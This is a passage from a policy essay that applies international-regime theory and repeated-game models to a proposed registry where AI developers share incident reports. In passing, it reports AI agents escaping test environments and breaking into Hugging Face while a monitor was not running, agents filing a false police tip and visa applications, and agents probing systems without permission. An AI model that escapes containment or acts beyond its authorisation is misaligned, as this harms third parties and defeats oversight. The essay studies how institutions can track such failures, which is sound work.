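- *r* is the cost of adding one kind within the registry.

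Suppose, using invented figures, that two developers need 40 hours of legal work to agree on exchanging one kind of information. Six developers form 15 pairs, so separate agreements would take 600 hours for each kind. Setting up a registry would take 2,400 hours, and adding each kind would take another 120 hours, or 20 per member, which is 480 fewer than separate agreements. With five kinds of information, the savings would equal the setup time, and with six or more, the registry would take less work overall.

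Ten developers form 45 pairs. Separate agreements between every pair would take 1,800 hours for each kind of incident, compared with 200 hours within the registry. The registry therefore saves 1,600 hours on each kind, and by the second it has saved more time than it took to set up.

| Kinds of information | Six members, separate agreements | Six members, registry | Ten members, separate agreements | Ten members, registry |
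|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 hours | 2,520 hours | 1,800 hours | 2,600 hours |
| 2 | 1,200 | 2,640 | 3,600 | 2,800 |
| 5 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 | 3,400 |
| 6 | 3,600 | 3,120 | 10,800 | 3,600 |

The number of members matters so much because the number of pairs grows roughly with its square, while the registry's work on each kind grows only in proportion to it. Three developers form three pairs. They would save 60 hours a kind and would need 40 kinds to recover the time spent setting up the registry, so a very small group has little reason to build one just to save on negotiation.

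The example probably makes large registries look better than they are, because it assumes that ten companies can agree on a constitution in the same amount of time as six companies. If founding instead took 160 hours for each pair of members, six companies would still spend 2,400 hours, but ten would spend 7,200 and would need five kinds of information to recover that time.

No developer has published figures of this sort, but the lack of a common framework already makes extra work for people who report flaws in AI models. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes researchers who do not know where to send a report. The organisations that receive reports collect different details, classify harms in incompatible ways and follow different rules about what they may pass on. Someone who reports the same flaw to several developers therefore has to repeat the work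 for each one.

*F* includes the cost of agreeing on what an incident is. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that the field had no consensus definition as of July 2025. The American guidance of October 2026 has since lowered that cost, because founders can adopt its definitions of a control incident and a near miss instead of negotiating their own. The US government has in effect covered part of the cost of setting up a registry.

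This comparison omits the benefit of exchanges that would happen only with a registry. Developers would not spend 600 hours negotiating separate agreements to share a kind of information worth less than that to them. Suppose that records of near misses were worth 300 hours of work to the six developers together. They would not negotiate 15 agreements to get these records, but sharing them through a registry would take 120 hours, for a gain of 180. Keohane called regimes efficient when they make possible beneficial agreements that separate negotiation would not. Near misses are a likely case, since developers rarely learn enough from one to justify a contract. But a registry that covered only such low-value kinds of information would need 14 of them to recover the hours spent founding it.

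### Issue density and increasing returns

Keohane used the term issue density for the number and importance of the issues that arise within one field. Separate agreements work well enough in a low-density field because they hardly affect one another, but in a high-density field governments cannot settle one question without affecting others. For example, a country may be able to cut its industrial tariffs safely only if others cut their agricultural tariffs, and whether its warships can pass through a strait may depend on wider decisions about territorial waters. Keohane predicted that denser fields would produce more demand for regimes, and more extensive regimes.

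Information about AI failures seems to be a dense issue area, because one incident can raise several issues at once. The Hugging Face break-in involved an escape from a test environment, an attack on another company, a demonstration of hacking skill and a monitor that was not running. If OpenAI had made separate agreements with a rival about vulnerabilities, dangerous capabilities and incidents, one might have required silence until a software maker had fixed the flaw, while another required a full account within days. The two companies would have had to work out during the emergency which agreement took precedence.

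When density is higher, a registry can save time with fewer kinds of information, because separate agreements have to be reconciled with one another. In the invented example, suppose each pair of developers spends ten extra hours reconciling the terms for every two kinds of information. Four kinds make six combinations, which adds 900 hours and brings the total for separate agreements from 2,400 to 3,300. If the registry's common rules avoid that work, it takes 2,880 hours for four kinds, so it saves time at the fourth kind instead of the sixth.

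Keohane acknowledged that density can also make a regime harder to set up. His example was the Law of the Sea negotiations of the 1970s, in which governments had to deal with many linked issues at once. Developers can keep *F* low by starting with a few kinds of information, but the registry may then cover too few to be worth its cost.

A registry takes fewer hours per kind of report as it covers more kinds, because members spread the work of founding it over all of them. With six members, the average per kind is 2,520 hours if the registry covers one kind, 600 if it covers five and 360 if it covers ten. Keohane also expected a stronger form of increasing returns, at least up to a point, in which each new issue takes less work to include than the one before. A registry could plausibly achieve this, since members could reuse the secure channel, list of trusted contacts and standard report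 form for each new kind of report. Both effects favour one broad registry over several narrow ones.

### Why registries are easier to keep than to found

Founding a registry is worthwhile for its members only if *N*(*a* − *r*) exceeds *F*. Once they have spent *F*, they cannot recover it, so keeping the registry is worthwhile if *a* exceeds *r*. In the six-member example, a registry for a single kind of information would never save its founders as many hours as they spent setting it up. If it already existed, they would still keep it, because running that exchange through the registry takes 120 hours and separate agreements would take 600.

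Keohane used sunk costs, an idea he took from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, to explain why regimes last even when every member would prefer somewhat different rules. Sunk costs can also keep a mediocre registry in place. Suppose a better design would cut the time needed to add a kind from 120 hours to 100. Members who had to spend another 2,400 hours founding it would have to add 120 kinds to make up that time. They will probably amend the existing registry instead, so coverage of anything its founders leave out, such as near misses, will depend on later amendments.

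### Alliances that keep re-forming

An invented example with three developers shows why Keohane thought transaction costs could be too low. Any two can form a body worth 12 units in total, and all three can form one worth 15. If all three join and share equally, each gets 5. Two of them can then leave and take 6 each. The third, left with nothing, can offer one of them 7 and keep 5 for itself. The developer this leaves out can make a similar offer, and so on. High transaction costs would stop this, because developers wouldn't found a new body every week if each one took 2,400 hours to set up.

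The cycle stops if the three together can produce at least 18, because each can then have 6 and no pair can do better alone. A simple exchange of incident reports should easily meet this condition. If reading one rival's reports is worth 6 to a developer, two members produce 12 between them. Three members produce 36, because each reads two rivals' reports. A pair would have reason to break away only if duplicate lessons reduced that total by more than half.

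Keohane's warning therefore applies less to a registry than to bodies that distribute something scarce, such as the power to write rules that competitors must follow. Announcing a new body has also become easy. Between July and October 2026, companies and governments proposed at least three that would handle AI incidents in some form. Developers could easily welcome all of these proposals without sending detailed reports to any of the bodies.

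### What the Frontier Model Forum has built

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025 is the best available evidence of what leading developers can set up among themselves. Its six participants make 15 pairs, as in the example, and on the example's invented figures three kinds of information would not recover their costs. But the agreement's three categories are broad, so this result does not settle whether the agreement is worth its costs. Vulnerabilities include both jailbreaks and poisoned training data, and dangerous capabilities range from help with biological weapons to offensive hacking. There is no obvious way to count the kinds of information within each category. Keohane admitted that issue density is similarly hard to measure, because a field has no precise boundary.

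The Forum kept the scope narrow on purpose. It argues that a well-defined set of risks brings together the teams that are building solutions and gets them the information they need. Members may use what they receive only for nine purposes:

- threat detection;
- safe model development;
- incident response plans;
- model evaluations;
- safeguards;
- safety research;
- internal safety guidance;
- monitoring;
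- finding vulnerabilities in their own systems.

Besides protecting commercial secrets, a fixed list lowers *r*, because companies do not have to negotiate permitted uses every time they send something.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information covered by their agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets and guidance on how models should answer biological and cybersecurity questions that have both harmless and harmful uses. These joint products are the most persuasive part of its account because they required members to work on the material together.

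Even so, the Forum has not published how many items members shared, how much each contributed, how quickly warnings arrived or which models changed as a result. It also has not said whether members share failures of their own agents, and the published terms do not require them to. Anthropic's July review, which followed a public blog post, suggests but does not prove that the decisive warning did not come through the private channel.

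Adding control incidents as a fourth category is probably the cheapest way to start a registry among these six companies. They already have the legal terms and the secure channel, and the uses already permitted, such as monitoring and incident response, would suit the new material. They would still have to agree on what to report and when. This is a smaller task than founding another organisation, even though reporting one's own mistake is more sensitive than warning about somebody else's attack.

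### Who pays to start one

A registry can benefit the group by more than it costs even if no potential funder would gain enough to justify paying for it. Keohane thought regimes needed political entrepreneurs, usually governments, that expect to gain more from organising cooperation than they spend on it. These entrepreneurs compare their costs with the discounted value of their own benefits, so savings years later count for less.

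In the six-member example, each kind of information saves the group 480 hours, or 80 hours per developer. The group gains once there are more than five kinds, but a developer that did all the founding work itself would need more than 30. Between those two numbers, a registry would benefit everybody, yet no developer would found it alone. A developer that received half of all the savings would need just over ten kinds, so a dominant actor can make a good founder. Developers can also split the founding work, but they must first agree on how.

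As the dominant power after the Second World War, the United States led the creation of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the GATT. Keohane argued that a sudden and severe crisis can also lead governments to create a regime, as when oil-importing countries set up the International Energy Agency (IEA) after the oil shock of the early 1970s to share supplies in an emergency. He also observed that new regimes usually grow out of older ones, because governments that have worked together before have some confidence in one another.

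No developer dominates frontier AI as the United States dominated the post-war economy. Keohane thought a few actors who deal with each other constantly could take the place of a dominant one. The three companies planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI fit that description. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that their talks began before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on AI companies to coordinate testing and auditing. All three had already worked together in the Forum.

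Unlike states, developers can ask their government to act as founder. The three companies first wanted federal oversight for their standards body. According to Stan, the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. A government could have shared the founding cost, required reluctant companies to join and provided some protection from antitrust claims. Without government backing, the companies must pay for the organisation themselves and persuade others to accept it.

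Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use, is a different kind of entrepreneur because it sells to companies throughout the industry. It presumably gains when businesses trust AI agents, whoever built them. Its share of the benefit may therefore be large enough to justify paying for an organisation that deals with other companies' failures. Nvidia already leads the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open technology for securing software and AI agents.

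The alliance was public by 28 July, one week after OpenAI's disclosure. Cawley (2026), in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*, raised the possibility that it was a response to the Hugging Face incident. The timing fits Keohane's account of crises, but Keohane also warned against assuming that an institution was created for the purpose it later served. A coalition of large companies is hard to assemble in a week, so the crisis may have brought the launch forward without causing it. The Forum's agreement came more than a year before the July incidents.

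In May 2026, two months before the break-ins, the Frontier Model Forum warned that a major incident could force decisions under pressure, when norms and institutions are hard to revise. Members who found a registry in a crisis may then live with a hurried design for years, because they tend to keep what they have already paid for.

### The bodies on offer

| Body | Founder | Intended members | Material on incidents | Stage |
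|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Forum's member firms | Six large developers so far | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | Signed March 2025; sharing under way |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Undecided | Standards for reporting incidents | Planned as of September 2026 |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange | Open Secure AI Alliance | Developers, deployers, suppliers, researchers and others | Certain incidents and near misses | Draft open for comment as of September 2026 |
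| AI information-sharing centre | US government | Operators of critical infrastructure | Security threats involving AI | Proposed July 2025 |
| Singapore's cross-border pilot | Singapore | Willing countries and other parties | Failures and near misses | Proposed October 2026 |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body. Stan describes proposed standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but the companies had not set out any enforcement powers.

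A body that handled both testing and incidents could require developers to test for a failure that a rival had reported. But its founders would have to settle several contested questions before the first report arrived.

The Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, is much closer to a registry. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (4 August 2026) names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the companies that contributed to the draft. They want a neutral organisation, not controlled by any single company or part of the industry, to collect reports in confidence, inform those affected and look for recurring failures. It could then publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings for others to use. With a common test, members would not each have to work out what to do about an incident.

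The draft also goes further than the other proposals in setting out members' duties. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists three reportable events: an AI system enters or exploits an outside system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. Members would also report certain near misses and preserve prompts, logs of the agent's actions and permission records. They would notify those affected as soon as possible and send the Exchange a confidential report within four business days. They would issue a preliminary public report within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90.

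Under a rule in the draft that applies directly to Anthropic's break-ins, a belief that the environment was simulated may explain an incident but does not remove the duty to report it. Anthropic found its first three incidents on Friday 24 July. Counting from then, its confidential report would have been due on Thursday 30 July, the day it published its account, so the deadline would have given rivals little or no earlier warning. It might have helped more with the false police tip, which Anthropic discovered on 28 September and made public on 9 October. But that tip and the visa applications went through public web forms and involved no obvious break-in, so the Exchange might not have required a report. The American definition of a control incident fits these cases better.

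The proposal's main weakness is its membership. The coalition quickly grew to more than 120 members (SiliconANGLE, *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*, 2026), but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were absent when it launched (Muncaster, *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, 2026). Keohane worried about this kind of self-selection, and added that a scheme for sharing research fails without its strongest members. The Exchange could learn about the July attack from Hugging Face, which detected it, but only OpenAI had the logs that showed why its agents had escaped.

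An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been very little pushback and that people wanted to share. But companies are more willing to share before they have an embarrassing incident to report, and the draft offers no safe harbour, a legal rule that would protect them from specified penalties when they report. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented the Exchange as a request for comments.

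The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a dedicated information-sharing centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, that would pass information about AI security threats to operators of critical infrastructure. A power company might learn from it that attackers were manipulating a particular kind of AI agent. The government would found the centre and could base it on existing ones in other industries, but its intended members mostly use AI rather than develop it. Developers would supply some of its warnings but would not necessarily learn about one another's failures.

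On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary cross-border AI incident-reporting pilot at an online leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland. He argued that lessons from serious incidents should not stay within one country or company, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). The pilot would begin with shared incident categories and secure reporting. Finland and Norway expected expert talks to follow, but EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) found no timetable.

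Wong wants to supplement safety information that now comes largely from the developers of frontier models. Singapore is not home to a leading developer, so it has a clear interest in better access to that information, but it cannot compel American companies to supply it. Starting with a small pilot keeps *F* low, and CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* (2026) reports that a willing group could start without waiting for everyone. The pilot would therefore be easy to launch, but it will contain few useful reports unless developers, or governments that already receive their reports, agree to contribute.

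If several of these bodies succeed, the divisions between them will create problems. Keohane noticed that governments tend to assign issues to departments according to which regime handles them. He also noticed that trades across departments are difficult because one department always loses. A developer might likewise assign the Forum to its security researchers, a standards authority to its policy staff and government reports to its lawyers, but an incident like the Hugging Face break-in would concern all three groups. Common report forms would help, and the Forum lists compatibility with new incident-reporting channels among its aims.

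### Members and outsiders

Keohane thought that regimes meant to control their members' behaviour tend to work when they include all the significant actors in a field. No existing or planned body for frontier AI comes close to including them all. The Forum's pilot includes six American companies, and in February it planned to extend voluntary sharing to non-members, starting with other frontier developers. Chinese companies, developers of open-weight models and small developers each present a different problem.

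Chinese developers' agents may fail for the same reasons as American ones, so excluding Chinese developers deprives both sides of useful cases. But some of the Forum's material concerns hacking and biological weapons, and American companies could hardly send that to China even if they wanted to. Diplomacy makes a common body harder still, because China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization while the United States leads a separate coalition called Pax Silica. CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026) reports that Singapore was still considering an invitation to the Chinese-backed organisation in September.

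The two sides might be able to share a shorter kind of report. A developer in Beijing could check its own tests for the failure behind the visa applications without learning anything about Claude's design. Singapore's pilot could share such lessons if both sides trusted its operator, while detailed reports stayed in smaller groups. Members would still have to decide case by case whether a lesson also revealed a way to attack someone.

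Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. When one causes an incident, the company running it has the logs, and the original developer may never hear of it. A registry that admits only developers would therefore not be enough. The Exchange's plan to include deployers and cloud providers, and to apply the same process to open and proprietary systems, suits these models better.

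Small developers have much to learn from a registry but fewer incidents to report, because they run fewer tests. They also have fewer people to write reports and handle confidential material. In the example, each member spends 20 hours on each kind of information. A company with thousands of staff would barely notice this work, but a start-up might. A registry could charge small members less and ask them for shorter reports, but larger members may then object that they supply most of the information.

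A registry can exclude outsiders by restricting who reads it. Keohane noted that regimes reserve some benefits for members, such as emergency oil from the IEA and loans from the IMF. Outsiders may still gain indirectly, as when the IMF steadies exchange rates. Companies outside a registry would similarly gain from safer products and published lessons. A registry could share full reports only with contributors and publish a short warning whenever other developers or the public might be at risk.

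Outsiders can also lose, and Keohane noted that they may lose more than the members gain. Exchanging incident reports does outsiders little harm, but a body that sets testing standards and certifies auditors could do much more. If customers came to expect a certified audit, a start-up would have to pay for one under rules that its three largest competitors had written. Joining would be formally voluntary, but the start-up might have no realistic alternative. This is a good reason to let small developers help govern such a body before its rules are settled, even though each additional participant makes it harder to set up.

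## Why a developer would report or stay silent

A developer that joins a registry still has to decide whether to file a report each time one of its agents misbehaves. Reporting burdens the developer and mainly helps its competitors. Keohane used the Prisoners' Dilemma game to explain how actors in this position can fail to cooperate even when they would all gain from it.

In the story behind the game, a district attorney questions two guilty partners separately. If neither confesses, each goes to prison for 30 days. If both confess, each gets a year. If only one confesses, he goes free and his partner gets five years. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve a year instead of 30 days.

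Six developers would face the same dilemma if each report lost the developer filing it 4 units of value and gained each of the other five 2 units. The table uses these illustrative figures to show what one developer gains or loses if each of the six has one incident and decides once whether to report it.

| | The other five report | The other five stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| It reports | 6 | −4 |
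| It stays silent | 10 | 0 |

Whatever the other five developers do, a developer's payoff is 4 higher if it stays silent than if it reports. If all six stay silent for this reason, each gets 0, whereas each would get 6 if all reported.

### Reporting as a repeated game

Keohane stressed that this gloomy result depends on playing only once. If the same players meet again and again, a player that cheats today may lose the benefits of cooperation later. Suppose that each member of a registry has one incident in every round, and that members who catch someone withholding a report stop reporting for good. Let

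- *n* be the number of members;
- *c* be what a report costs the member that files it;
- *b* be what the report is worth to each other member;
- δ be the value today of one unit received in the next round;
- *q* be the probability that the others detect a withheld report.

When everyone reports, each member gains (*n* − 1)*b* − *c* per round. Gains in the next round count for δ of their value, gains in the round after that for δ², and so on. These weights add up to δ/(1 − δ), so cooperation from the next round onwards is worth δ((*n* − 1)*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ) today. A member that withholds a report saves *c* now and loses that future with probability *q*. It therefore has reason to report if

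*c* ≤ *q*δ((*n* − 1)*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ)

With six members, *b* = 2 and δ = 0.8, the weights on future rounds add up to 4. If a developer loses 4 by reporting, each member still gains 6 per round, so future cooperation is worth 4 × 6 = 24. A developer does at least as well by reporting as by staying silent if 4 ≤ 24*q*, which holds when at least one in six withheld reports is detected.

| Cost of a report | Gain per round if all report | Value today of future rounds | Detection needed |
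|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 32 | 1 in 16 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 1 in 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 16 | 3 in 8 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | Certain |
| 9 | 1 | 4 | No rate is enough |

When the cost of reporting doubles from 4 to 8, the detection rate needed to sustain full reporting rises sixfold. A higher cost makes silence more tempting and membership less valuable, so members have less to lose. At a cost of 9, every member would still gain from full reporting, but even perfect detection could not sustain it. An operator may therefore achieve more by lowering the cost of reporting than by putting the same effort into catching silent members.

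The result also depends on how much members value the future. If δ falls from 0.8 to 0.5, a registry with reporting costs of 4 has to detect two of every three withheld reports. δ reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next round. Keohane noted that states rarely disappear. Companies, however, fail or merge, and a developer that expects one company to win the AI race within a few years has little reason to protect a long exchange of reports.

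More members make cooperation easier in this model because one report helps every reader at no extra cost to its author. At a cost of 4, four members would need to detect half of all withheld reports, while ten would need only one in 14. *A Theory of International Co-operation* reaches a more cautious result using another many-player version of the Prisoners' Dilemma, in which only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation. That limit ranges from fewer than three countries to at least 200, depending on the problem.

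That study assumes that an agreement must be rational for the group as well as for each member. Ending a registry for good after catching one offender would fail this test, because the other five members would each get nothing, when they could each get 4 per round by expelling the offender and carrying on. Expulsion deters a self-interested member just as well, since an offender gets nothing in either case.

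### Serious incidents and honest mistakes

Members probably lose the most by reporting the worst incidents. Suppose that half of incidents are minor and half are serious, and that a member loses 2 by reporting a minor one and 8 by reporting a serious one. The average loss is 5, so full reporting is worth 5 per round and 20 over the future. Members would report a minor incident if the chance of detection was at least one in ten, but a serious one only if it was at least four in ten. A registry that detected a quarter of withheld reports could fill up with minor incidents and contain no serious ones.

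Two things may offset this. Serious incidents are more likely to have victims who complain, so *q* may be higher for them. Reports of serious incidents may also be more useful, but that gives the developer little reason to file one, because other members get the benefit.

The model also assumes that members can tell a withheld report from an honest oversight. If competitors had found Anthropic's January break-in before Anthropic did, they could easily have suspected concealment. Suppose that each of six members has a 5% chance per round of an honest oversight that the others discover and punish. The chance that the registry gets through a round without such a mistake ending it is 0.95<sup>6</sup>, or about 74%. Because the registry is less likely to last, future cooperation is worth less, and at a cost of 4 the necessary detection rate rises from one in six to nearly one in two. Members would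 do better to forgive a late report if the developer found the incident and reported it itself.

A developer can also avoid deciding whether to report by not looking for incidents. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) warns that a legal duty to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. A voluntary registry could have the same effect, since a member that never searches its transcripts has no known incidents to withhold. Monitoring would then have to detect members that don't search for incidents as well as those that don't report them.

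The events of July 2026 fit the model only partly. Hugging Face had already announced the attack on its systems, so OpenAI had little hope of keeping its part secret. But the two victims Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing, and Anthropic published its account anyway. Perhaps it expected the facts to come out later, thought candour would earn it trust, or considered disclosure right. For a company with any of these motives, the net disadvantage of reporting is smaller than the model's *c*.

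### What developers and states stand to lose

*b* and *c* represent very different things for a company than for a government. A state that reports a disease outbreak is a useful comparison.

| | Developer reporting an AI incident | State reporting an outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Lost business | Customers leave or delay purchases | Trade and travel fall |
| Standing | Share price and reputation suffer | Prestige suffers |
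| Response of authorities | Regulators investigate, and legal exposure grows | Other governments may impose restrictions |
| Work | Engineers reconstruct the event and write it up | Officials and scientists investigate |
| Benefit from others' reports | Warning of failures to look for in its own systems | Warning of threats that may cross its borders |

The work and the warnings are much alike in the two cases, but lost business differs because of who causes it. When a country reports an outbreak, other governments decide whether to close their borders to it, and those governments may belong to the same regime. They can promise one another restraint, which would lower *c* for all of them. Developers can't promise restraint on behalf of their customers and investors, most of whom will never belong to the registry.

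Developers also differ from countries in how much they can lose to competitors. A customer who leaves one developer may well go to another member that has just read the report. A country that loses visitors may also lose them to a neighbour, but it keeps its citizens and most of its economy, whereas a company can lose enough customers to go out of business.

Kolt and colleagues list reputational damage and the exposure of commercially sensitive information among the obstacles for developers. They add that a company may hold back because it has no assurance that its competitors will take the same business risks. The first table shows this risk, where a developer that reports while the other five stay silent ends up with −4.

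A developer gets some of the benefit of its own report. If a competitor's agent causes a serious accident, customers may lose confidence in every company's agents, and governments may restrict them all. A report that prevents the accident therefore also protects the developer that filed it. If that protection is worth 2, a developer that would otherwise lose 6 by reporting loses only 4 overall, and the necessary detection rate falls from three in eight to one in six. States have the same interest in stopping a disease abroad before it reaches them.

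### Free-riding and self-selection

Free-riding means benefiting from others' contributions without contributing. An outsider free-rides on a registry by learning from reports that members publish. A member free-rides by reading everyone else's reports and withholding its own. The registry can stop the outsider by restricting access, but it can stop the member only if someone notices that a report is missing.

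Keohane took his account of this problem from the economist Mancur Olson. In a large group, each person's contribution makes so little difference that a self-interested person keeps the money and hopes others will pay. Olson thought small groups could do better because their members watch and respond to one another. Keohane applied this idea to the advanced industrial countries, where a few governments conduct most of the important negotiations.

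With only six developers, one that stays silent deprives each of the others of a fifth of the reports it should receive. But a small membership helps developers less than it helps governments that bargain over trade, because governments can see a new tariff, while developers usually cannot see an incident in a competitor's test environment.

Companies that join groups to share information about cyberattacks, such as the FBI's InfraGard, can end up withholding it, according to the trade magazine Network Computing. Unless something changes their incentives, members typically wait for others to share because they don't want to expose their own weaknesses. If everyone waits, members learn little from the group.

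Free-riding also affects who joins. Keohane expected the states with little to give to be the keenest to share research, and they would have less incentive to pay for their own. Davis Bobrow and Robert Kudrle's study of the International Energy Agency's research programme, which he cited, found that commercial interests and other national rivalries seemed to have blocked extensive cooperation. Governments that had agreed to share oil in an emergency were much less willing to share technology that their companies might sell.

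In the reporting game, a registry may struggle to keep its most useful member. Suppose a leading developer already knows half of what its competitors can teach it. Each of their reports is worth 1 to it instead of 2, so each round it receives 5, loses 4 by reporting and gains 1 overall. It will report reliably only if detection is certain. A start-up that has an incident in one round out of four receives 10 per round, loses 1 on average and gains 9. A detection rate of one in nine is enough to make it report reliably, but it contributes only a quarter as many reports as the leading developer.

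Conscience can make the imbalance worse. In an example from Keohane, one player feels too guilty to cheat and the other cares only about itself. The first cooperates, the second takes advantage, and neither has a reason to change. A developer that would report out of principle is a valuable first member for a registry, but its competitors can read its reports for years without sharing anything in return.

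### Access for contributors

Olson observed that some large groups survive by attaching private benefits to membership. American farmers who joined the Farm Bureau helped pay for lobbying that benefited all farmers, but they could also get cheap insurance. International regimes do the same. The IEA offers its members emergency oil, and countries that refused to accept the GATT's rules could lose its guarantee of treatment as favourable as any other trading partner received.

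Economists call something a public good if non-contributors can't be kept from using it and one person's use leaves as much for everyone else. Reading an incident report leaves it just as available to others, but a registry's operator can keep non-contributors out with a password. Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers who contribute information should receive it from other developers. Contributors would see material on risks, harms and safeguards, while details of how a company builds its models would go only to governments.

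This rule deals well with outsiders and gives members a reason to contribute something, though not necessarily the reports that others need. A developer could keep its access by filing a trivial incident every few months while withholding anything embarrassing. To prevent this, the operator would have to detect what the developer had left out. A careful developer with no incidents might also lose access, but the operator could solve this by counting a documented search that found nothing as a contribution.

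Restricting access also influences the leading developer least, because in the example it gains only 1 per round from membership. The other members would lose more by expelling it than it would lose by leaving. Like the Farm Bureau, the registry could offer members something besides reports, such as ready-made tests or cheaper insurance. If this were worth 2 per round to the leading developer, its gain would rise from 1 to 3, and the detection rate needed to keep it reporting would fall from 100% to about 33%.

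Kolt and colleagues also suggest a bond, which developers would pay before joining and get back in instalments as long as they took part in good faith. In the model, future cooperation is worth 8, so a developer would file a report that costs 8 only if withholding it were certain to be detected. If a member caught withholding a report also lost a deposit of 8, it would risk 16, and detecting half of all withheld reports would be enough. But this effect shrinks with each repayment. For a bond to work in later years, members would have to keep part of it on deposit until they left.

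### When a rival gains more

The analysis so far has assumed that each developer cares only about its own results. Joseph Grieco, a Realist critic of Keohane, argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that Keohane and like-minded scholars had misunderstood how the lack of a world government discourages cooperation. In his view, a state also has to worry about relative gains, meaning what it gains compared with a rival, because a partner could later use its new strength against it. Keohane had acknowledged that governments that value status may resist a mutually beneficial deal if it helps others more, but his theory assumed that they focus on their own gains.

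Grieco put the point in a formula, which Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, reports in slightly different notation:

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

Here *V* is what the state gains, *W* is what its partner gains, and *k* is how much the state minds the gap between them. *U* is the deal's value to the state with that gap taken into account. Grieco thought *k* was always above zero, even between allies.

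Suppose a developer would make a net gain of 3 from reporting an incident, because other members would help it find the cause, and a rival that runs similar agents would gain 8. If *k*, the weight the developer gives to the gap between the two gains, is 0.7, the report is worth 3 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5 to the developer. It therefore stays silent, even though the report would have left both companies better off. The developer would report at any *k* below 0.6.

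Lieshout showed that the formula has states accepting some deals that they would refuse on Grieco's own description of how states behave. Grieco wrote that a state will leave, limit its commitment or refuse to join if its partners gain more. In Lieshout's example, one state gains 25 and its partner 60, so the first state should refuse on that description. But with *k* at 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × (60 − 25) = 0.5, and the state accepts.

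Lieshout's more important objection is that Grieco left out what happens if the parties do not cooperate. A state may dislike an alliance that benefits its partner more, but it will join if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. Developers face a milder version of this problem. Suppose that, without the report, a similar failure would lead to restrictions that lowered each company's payoff by 4. With no gap between the companies, silence would be worth −4 to the developer. Reporting would still be worth −0.5, so it is now the better choice.

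The size of a developer's *k* depends on what a rival can do with its gain. Morrow (1997), in *When Do “Relative Gains” Impede Trade?*, argues that a state can respond to a rival's growing strength by arming itself. Trade therefore leaves a state worse off only if the benefits are very unequal or states put a large share of them into their armed forces. A developer could similarly invest more in its own products, and its rival will not spend everything it saves on taking customers. A report that helps a rival avoid breaking into a stranger's database probably gives the rival only a small commercial advantage. A report that helps it release a new agent three months earlier could be a real loss to the developer that wrote it.

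Relative gains can be added to the reporting game, with *k* at 0.7 and the cost of a report at 4. A member that withholds one report gets 10 in that round, while the others get 4 each. It saves the 4 that the report would have cost, and its lead of 6 over the others is worth another 4.2 (0.7 × 6). If the others respond to detection by ending the registry, they now have to detect about one withheld report in three to deter withholding.

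Expulsion works better against such a member. An expelled member gets nothing while the remaining five get 4 each, so it falls behind in every round. A developer tempted to withhold a report because it fears losing ground wants to stay in the registry for the same reason.

In Grieco's formula, a state gains from being ahead and loses from being behind, although he called states "defensive positionalists", whose main aim is to stop others from advancing at their expense. A defensive developer might care only about falling behind. *Cooperation under comparison* (Stark and Kosiorowski, 2026) uses a similar assumption in a game where players dislike being worse off than others. In the registry, this assumption makes cooperation easier than it would be among members who ignore their rivals, provided that the penalty is expulsion.

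| What a member cares about | Detection needed if it ends the registry | Detection needed if it leads to expulsion |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own results | 17% | 17% |
| Its own results and being ahead or behind | 34% | 23% |
| Its own results and not falling behind | 17% | 11% |

These results depend on members having similar numbers of incidents and learning about as much from one another. Differences in what they gain should then even out over time. In the earlier example, the rival gained 8 and the reporting company 3. A company that expected its rivals to keep gaining more would have a reason not to join.

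### Whether six developers are enough

Duncan Snidal replied to Grieco that relative gains generally matter less as the number of states increases. If there are only two states, any gain one makes relative to the other is the other's loss. With many states, a deal that helps one partner more than the other may still leave both ahead of everyone else, and a state that refuses such deals falls behind those that accept them.

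The earlier figures illustrate the reply, assuming a developer compares itself with the average of its rivals. Suppose it privately shares a report with one rival and gains 3, while the rival gains 8. If there are no other companies in the market, the deal is worth −0.5 to the developer. If there is one more rival, which gains nothing, the average rival gains 4 and the deal is worth 2.3. If there are six developers in all and the other four rivals gain nothing, the average rival gains 1.6, less than the sharing developer's 3, and the deal is worth about 4.

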